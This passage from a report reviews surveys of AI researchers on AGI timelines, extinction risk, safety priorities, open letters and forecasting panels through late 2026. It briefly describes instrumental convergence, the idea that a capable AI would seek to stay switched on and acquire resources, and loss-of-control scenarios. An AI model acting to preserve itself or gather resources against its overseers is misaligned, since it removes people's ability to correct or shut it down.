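When Gates contacted the participants again five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. If one conversation could have a lasting effect on so many participants, many of the original opinions can't have been very settled. Some participants may have exaggerated the effect out of politeness, since the interviewer plainly cared about the subject. Those who reported a lasting effect also didn't necessarily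 become more concerned.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their familiarity with specific safety concepts and their reactions to common arguments. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Yet 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most of the experts therefore agreed that researchers should be concerned without knowing the term for one of the main reasons.

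The 21% figure probably understates how many had come across the idea of instrumental convergence, since people can know the idea without knowing its name. Anyone who has read the summary of Russell's argument in the AI Impacts survey has encountered it, because the summary states that a capable system will prefer to continue existing and to acquire resources.

Field also found that the experts fell roughly into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with the safety concepts, so the sceptics' lack of concern in this sample can't be explained by their having, as a group, studied the arguments and rejected them. The finding doesn't show that learning the concepts would have worried them, since people who find the subject silly have little reason to learn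 its vocabulary. Grace and colleagues describe the same selection problem. Individual sceptics may also know the arguments very well, as Hubert Dreyfus did when he refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire.

### What the field publishes

Papers are a better guide than surveys to how researchers spend their working time. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri, Dallas Card and colleagues examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They recorded which qualities the papers presented as valuable. Performance, generalisation to new data, efficiency and novelty were among the most common. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed potential harm.

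The 1% covers harm of any kind, so the share that considered superintelligence was probably no larger. Researchers may have discussed the fate of humanity elsewhere, since a nine-page paper on training neural networks faster is not the usual place for it. But these were among the most admired papers in the field, so researchers evidently did not need to consider consequences to succeed.

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both benefits and harms. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of these statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) and identified areas of impact including bias, privacy, labour and the environment. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors report, among other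 things, whether they have discussed potential negative effects.

The conference asked only about the consequences of each paper, so even a conscientious impact statement would probably not have discussed where the field as a whole was heading. If superintelligence comes from thousands of small improvements, each author can truthfully write that their own improvement makes little difference, and nobody has to write about the combined effect.

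*The state of global AI safety research* (2024), by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022. Annual output roughly quadrupled over that period, but safety made up about 2% of AI research. The share devoted to superintelligence must be smaller, since much safety research is about making ordinary systems reliable.

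Safety's 2% share of papers fits badly with the surveys, in which 70% of researchers in 2023 wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. That share may still be reasonable for a specialised subject, and a few good papers could matter more than many poor ones. The count also misses companies' unpublished work, and as the leading companies publish less, papers become a poorer record of what their staff are thinking about.

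### Doubt that scaling will get there

Some researchers don't examine where scaling leads because they don't think it leads to superhuman machines. About a fifth of the people Gates interviewed thought AGI would never happen, most often because they couldn't see how the progress they knew of would lead to it.

In March 2025, sixteen years after Horvitz and Selman's panel met at Asilomar, AAAI published the report of its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The report included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI, and 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

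Doubt about scaling is a fair reason to reject a forecast that just extends the curve of computing power, but a weaker reason to ignore the endpoint, because somebody may find what scaling lacks. Russell shares the doubt and still wants people to prepare. The word "current" in AAAI's question is also ambiguous, since developers change their methods every year. Much of the recent progress has come from training models to reason through problems by trial and error and letting them compute for longer before they answer. A respondent could count this as more scaling or as the new idea that scaling lacked.

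Events since the report have made the strong form of this doubt harder to hold. By the autumn of 2026, AI had produced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that Klainerman had to account for. Mathematics is only one kind of task, so sceptics can still argue that AI lacks something, but whatever it lacks has not stopped it from solving problems that had defeated the best human mathematicians.

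A small poll suggests opinion may have become less sceptical too. The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian news site. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. About 52% thought reaching AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. The poll is too small, and its question too different from AAAI's, to measure how far opinion has moved.

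Some respondents believed that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough but also that it already existed or would within five years. About 22% of all respondents said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Together that is 66%, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both views.

Twenty-three people said that AGI already existed, but only twenty said that current methods were enough to reach it, so at least three people gave answers that seem inconsistent. They may have thought that the breakthrough had already happened, or answered each question without looking back at the one before.

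## 2016 to 2025: what researchers hope and fear from superhuman AI

Researchers disagree about how AI might surpass people, and they are also unsure whether the result would be good. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and to judge how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run. Respondents assigned probabilities to five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

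### Hope and fear in the same people

So about a third of all respondents (68% × 48% ≈ 33%) expected things to go well but still gave disaster at least a 5% chance. In the whole sample, 58% gave disaster at least that chance, so optimists made up more than half of that group. Among pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which found much the same mixture. Bao and colleagues grouped respondents by how they rated the risks and benefits of AI. The largest group, 40.9%, rated both as high, and only 20.6% were plainly positive. Sandberg and Bostrom had noticed the pattern among their 35 respondents in 2011.

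It makes sense to have both hopes and fears about superhuman AI, because the same ability could produce good or bad results. A machine that outdoes every biologist could cure diseases or design new ones, and someone who expects such a machine may have little idea which it will do.

Researchers' hopes for superhuman AI have fallen more than their fears have risen. The median chance they gave an extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%. Between 2022 and 2023, the average chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Perhaps a year of using ChatGPT made powerful AI seem less dangerous, but nobody asked respondents about that.

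### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit.

| Cause and time limit in the question | Answers in 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
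| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general question, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for the version with a hundred-year limit. A journalist can therefore report the answers to the general question as "5%" or "16%", depending on whether they use the median or the mean.

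In both 2022 and 2023, the median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are not fully consistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be the more likely of the two. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. They probably found a disaster easier to believe in when the question described how it might happen.

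The general question also produced a higher mean than the 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, even though that category is broader and its question assumes HLMI exists. The format may explain this difference, because respondents to the HLMI question had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Differences of this size suggest that the estimates are accurate to within a factor of two at best.

It is also unclear what sort of disaster respondents had in mind. AI Impacts says in its FAQ on the survey's methods that extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, since some people wrote in other outcomes, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. When Karger and colleagues asked in 2022 about extinction alone by 2100, the median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters.

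By December 2024 the median for the general question had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Across all three versions, the share answering at least 10% rose from roughly 47% to 51%, and 26% of the 2024 respondents gave at least 25%.

### What researchers want done

Russell warns that a highly capable machine may deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Most ESPAI respondents consider this problem important, but they do not generally think working on it today is more valuable than working on other problems in AI. In 2023, 36% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, and 21% thought it was much harder.

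These answers are less contradictory than they sound. The value of working on a problem today depends partly on whether anyone can make progress on it yet, and people who think this problem is much harder than others in the field have some reason to doubt that. In 2023 one could also argue that researchers needed more capable systems to study the problem properly, though that argument weakens as systems improve.

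Researchers are more supportive of safety research in general. The share who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. AI Impacts defines such research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so it includes work unrelated to Russell's problem. In 2023 half of those asked saw bias in AI listed among the examples, but this did not change the results. More safety research is also easy to support because the question doesn't mention what society would have to give up for it.

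Researchers are split on slowing down, which would have a more obvious downside. Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 39% | 34% |

The narrow lead for faster progress had disappeared by the end of 2024, and the share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Only about a third chose a slower pace, even though AI Impacts had told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the usual objection that rivals would carry on. Some people who expect AI to cure diseases may think that getting it sooner outweighs a small chance of catastrophe. Playtech reports that in the much smaller Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40% of researchers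 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

### Surveys that found less fear of extinction

Other surveys of AI researchers give a calmer impression. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked people who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the target population, about 5%, took part.

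That result is hard to compare with the ESPAI's. "Plausible" doesn't specify a probability, so of two people who both put the chance at 5%, one could agree with the statement and the other disagree. The statement also covers only decisions made by AI systems, not people using AI to build weapons. But a nuclear war could fall well short of extinction, which should have made it easier to agree.

O'Donovan and her or his fellow researchers at University College London went about it differently.

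*Visions, values, voices*, first published in March 2025, reports a survey of researchers who had posted AI preprints. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 wrote an answer, and the team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. Only 3% named existential risk.

No single worry dominated the answers. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 93% of researchers did not name jobs, but that doesn't mean they don't care about unemployment. Another 4% named alignment and control, which the team counted separately from existential risk, although people expect AI to cause extinction mainly through loss of control.

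Researchers can give different answers when asked for the probability of extinction and when asked an open question about their worries, without either answer being wrong. An open question shows what is on their mind, which may not include every risk they consider possible. For example, a researcher might see a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause something like extinction, and be almost certain that fake videos will distort the next election. This researcher would say 10% when asked for the probability of extinction, but may well say fake videos when asked for one worry, because they are closer and easier to picture.

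A 10% chance of losing everything is far worse than a distorted election, so we might expect anyone who fully believed their own 10% estimate to mention it. Only 3% did, which suggests that many researchers are not very confident in these probabilities.

The ESPAI supports this reading. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said "substantial" or "extreme" for false information such as deepfakes, and 79% said so for the manipulation of public opinion. In 2024, fewer than half said so for either of two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals (46% and 43%). The two surveys therefore largely agree about which worries come first, although in the ESPAI nearly half of respondents were also seriously concerned about some lower-ranked scenarios.

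Experts' top concerns about AI differ from their ratings of severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity.

Researchers' answers also depend on the topic of the conversation. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the interviews were about that risk, and the interviewers had chosen people at leading companies and universities.

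In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the London team, answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because a survey that asks for one worry can't show that people are unconcerned about the others. Etzioni made a similar mistake when he treated a distant date as a lack of worry. The survey better supports the team's claim that researchers worry mainly about how people will use AI. The team also found that 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

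Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the survey came before reasoning models. The findings are therefore dated, but the timing explains little of their difference from the ESPAI, since AI Impacts collected its 2024 answers only five months later.

### Objections to the questions

O'Donovan and colleagues think the ESPAI's design undermines its value because it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Several AI researchers had made related complaints in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which Scientific American published soon after the 2023 results came out.

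Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them told respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and that almost any answer could therefore support an alarming conclusion. His objection is fair for the question on good and bad outcomes, but it doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, which don't make that assumption and didn't produce lower estimates.

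Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it. He thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and left the imagined AI's capabilities vague. He is right that we can learn little about what a person fears from a probability alone. But more detail would not necessarily have produced lower estimates, since the one extinction question that named a cause, loss of control, had the highest median.

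Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people were more likely to reply, which might lower the quality of the answers. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of an extremely bad outcome, so having more junior respondents probably didn't change that result much.

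Critics also suspected that funding had influenced the questions, because AI Impacts has received money from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. In the later FAQ she added that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. Much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce non-response bias, and she thought it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then deliberately reintroduce the bias.

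That is a good answer to the suspicion that AI Impacts bent its results, but a weaker one to the charge that people preoccupied with extinction will ask about it. AI Impacts plainly did ask about it, though this did not force anyone's answer, because respondents could enter zero. Half of them had also considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the extinction question.

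Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and wanted funding for research that would properly assess each risk and benefit. Grace says much the same about her own numbers, so they disagree mainly about whether rough guesses are worth publishing before that research is done.

### What researchers have signed

Signing a public statement commits a person to a demand, unlike answering a survey in private. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Russell signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July.

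Those who refused to sign had different reasons. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he disagreed with the letter's premise, and Andrew Ng called the moratorium a terrible idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Margaret Mitchell and other AI ethics researchers objected that it focused on hypothetical future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing.

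Six months is a tenth of the five years in the ESPAI's question about pace, so the letter's demand was probably closer to "somewhat slower" than to "much slower". About a third of researchers preferred one of those two options that autumn, so the signatories were part of a sizable minority of the field.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in May 2023, is a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks. Many more people in the industry could accept this statement than a pause. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Altman, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who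 had recently left Google and had not signed the March letter.

LeCun again did not sign. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, he puts the chance of doom below 0.01%, compared with 20% for Bengio and 10–20% for Hinton. The three shared the Turing Award for the same line of research, yet LeCun's estimate is at least a thousand times lower than either of the others'. The statement also required very little of its signatories. It did not specify who should do what, so a company could sign it and go on building larger models, as several did.

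In a new statement in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with people from well outside the field, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

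Russell described this as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. But researchers split almost evenly into three camps on a question as general as how fast AI should progress, so the required broad consensus that superintelligence is safe could take a very long time to reach. The statement also does not specify who would decide that the field had reached it.

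## 2025 and 2026: how the forecasts of expert panels, safety leaders and company leaders compare

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a few months before the October 2025 statement called for a scientific consensus on superintelligence. Some of the panel's forecasts count as right or wrong according to what the panelists themselves later agree has happened.

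### A panel that settles its own questions

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025, sends out new questions about once a month and plans to continue through 2028. The panel started with 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and a large sample of the American public answer the same questions. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, whereas ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so a change in LEAP's results is more likely to mean that people have changed their minds.

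Most LEAP questions have answers that anyone can look up later, such as the share of American electricity that AI uses in a given year. Nobody will publish an official figure for how fast AI has progressed, so for a few questions the institute asks what the panel will say when the time comes, and it can then score the forecasts against the panel's later answer.

In the first wave, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cancer cures on its own. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

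*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which published these results, reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Two readers pointed out on an online forum that the experts had been asked to forecast a share of votes, not a probability. These can differ widely, since a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

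The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to say it happened even if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25%. Because the institute scores answers by their squared error, the expert's best answer is 25%, not 20%. Someone who considers rapid progress impossible, but expects a quarter of the panel to say wrongly that it happened, should also answer 25%.

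Few people do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted giving a plain probability. So the 23% probably mixes vote shares and probabilities, and no later correction can separate them. Within a few weeks, the institute corrected the report's description to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The readers also objected to the scenarios. Even the "slow" one included AI that handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that can load a dishwasher. Panelists had no slower option. The institute replied that they only had to pick the closest match. That is a fair defence, but it means that a vote for "slow" covers everything from that level of progress to none.

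### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote describes the bar as "top human performance", which is stricter, but panelists presumably worked from the full definition.)

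The institute again relied on the panel's later judgment, but this time asked for a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panelists will agree that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The institute's heading gives 2050 without saying that this median assumes AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% at about 2057. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians, but 2057 is the figure to compare with ESPAI's 2042, which already allows for the possibility that HLMI never arrives.

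The date may also be late because it includes the time the panel would need to agree. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by a few years of argument about whether it is AGI, should answer later than 2040. The institute has planned the panel only through 2028, so it isn't clear who would vote on the question in 2050.

Despite its title, the institute's post reports a shift since 2025 in how much panelists expect AI to matter by 2040, not in when they expect AGI. In both waves, they rated AI's expected importance on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is level 9, and the rise of humans is level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'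 from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

These changes are small given nine months of fast progress. But experts now give an 11% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as the rise of humans did, and another 24% chance that it will matter as much as agriculture did.

The ninth wave followed within days and covered risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median expert put it at 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the estimate for 2030 is more than twelve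 times as high.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. The rapid scenario, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, is about as close as LEAP has come to asking where AI scaling leads.

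### Fifty-nine safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees when they expected AGI. The organisers defined it as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Among the 59 people who let them publish their answers, the median year was 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI and 2030 for a 25% chance.

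The 50% dates for AGI given by people at the summit ranged from 2027 to 2045. Even the latest of these was five years earlier than the median LEAP expert's, ignoring that expert's 20% chance of no AGI this century.

The attendees also gave a median probability of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. Some stressed that the two outcomes are different. One put extinction below 10% but thought a permanent loss of power quite likely, and added that such a future need not be bad. LEAP's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% even when they assumed rapid progress, but a peaceful loss of power wouldn't count as a catastrophe in their question, so the two groups' views may be closer than their numbers are.

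The organisers acknowledge that the sample leans towards people who already believe these risks deserve attention. It probably also leans towards short timelines, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to spend a career on its dangers now, and researchers who worry mainly about present harms are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The survey is good evidence of what this community believes, which matters because the community advises companies and governments, but it doesn't represent experts in general.

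### How the AI Futures Project got back to 2027

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. As Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The project's members have since revised their own forecasts several times, and they forecast stages of AI research, which surveys seldom do:

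- An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

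At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2029. News articles treated this as a retreat from *AI 2027*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their medians had moved gradually. They were also very uncertain; in January, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

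The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, brought the dates forward again. It moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. By August the forecasts were slightly earlier still. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also admitted to "huge weaknesses" in their original method. It relied on the research nonprofit METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, judged by the time the task takes a person. Nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. So they added methods based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their engineers.

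The main revision to the forecasts came in November. On 5 November METR published a report by four researchers who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The group also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

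They interpret METR's numbers as showing that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold (presumably because 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7). In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Speeding up progress 1.7-fold also takes more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress depends on computing power too, and faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments.

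Lifland and colleagues then projected the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when restricted to futures that match METR's estimate, and a later date when those futures must also match a slower pace last May.

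This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the methods start from an estimate of the same company's recent progress. If that estimate is wrong, most of them will be wrong too. The public can't check the estimate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors.

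The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but that some went too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He wonders why the report surprised anyone, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If he is right, part of the November revision reflects information that was already available.

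### Metaculus and the company leaders

The forecasting site Metaculus combines predictions that anyone can enter. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That matches the safety leaders' median, but it is for a less capable system. Metaculus has to settle its questions by checkable criteria, such as passing a list of tests, and a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most people's jobs. The site's users have a good record on short-term questions, but this is only partly reassuring because none of those questions was about an unprecedented event.

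Company leaders give the earliest dates, usually without a probability. In December 2024, Elon Musk of xAI thought AI might exceed the intelligence of all humans by 2027 or 2028. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

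In August 2025 Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AI with all human cognitive abilities in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it in two to three years. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of reaching "Minimal AGI", a modest version of AGI, before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

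In September 2026, OpenAI said in a post called "Research acceleration" that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a target rather than a forecast. It shows what OpenAI will spend money on, and companies can miss their targets, but the date is only months later than the AI Futures Project's forecast for a similar system.

Company leaders have reasons to exaggerate, because predicting a date two years away helps them raise money and recruit. They also see models that nobody outside their companies has used. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a short timeline reflects these incentives and how much reflects inside knowledge, so the leaders' forecasts deserve some weight, but less than a forecast from someone equally well informed who doesn't have the same incentives.

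### Twelve surveys and one missing question

The table lists the main surveys of experts since 2012. For ESPAI, the first year is for HLMI and the year in brackets is for FAOL.

| Asked | Respondents | What the machine must do | 50% year | Forecast for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 170, in Müller and Bostrom's four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 10% within 2 years of HLMI, 75% within 30 |
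| March 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows, for Etzioni | Surpass the best humans in practically every field | No year: 68% said more than 25 years, 25% never | This was the only question |
| 2016 | 352, ESPAI | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 (2136) | 50% within 30 years of HLMI |
| Early 2017 | 200 AI experts, for Walsh | Same as 2012–2013 | 2061 | None reported |
| 2018 | 164 conference participants, for Gruetzemacher | Human-level AI | 2074 | None reported |
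| 2019 | 296, for Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economic tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 | None reported |
| 2022 | 738, ESPAI | Same as ESPAI 2016 | 2060 (2164) | Same question as 2016 |
| 2023 | 2,778, ESPAI | Same as ESPAI 2016 | 2047 (2116) | 10% within 2 years of HLMI, 60% within 30 |
| December 2024 | 1,580, ESPAI | Same as ESPAI 2016 | 2042 (2098) | Same question as 2016 |
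| February 2026 | 59 safety leaders | Over 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 | None reported |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | 90% of non-physical tasks, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall | None reported |
| October 2026 | 103 researchers, for Cybernews | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a trained person | No year: 46% said now or within 2 years, 66% within 5 | None reported |

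The Cybernews poll deserves the least weight because it had few respondents, its definition is easy to meet, some of the answers seem inconsistent, and its results are counts of people instead of probabilities. But it is the only one of the twelve from the second half of 2026.

Only half of these surveys produced any figure for superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom, and the ESPAI team, asked how soon it would follow HLMI, so readers must combine two uncertain estimates to get a date.

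Only Etzioni asked when superintelligence will arrive, and the latest answer respondents could choose was "more than 25 years". So no survey in the table gives a year by which experts think superintelligence is as likely as not to have arrived. Even the summit's organisers, whose guests worry a great deal about superintelligence, asked only when AGI will arrive. The detailed forecasts for AI beyond AGI come from company leaders and from small groups such as the AI Futures Project.

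### Why the dates differ

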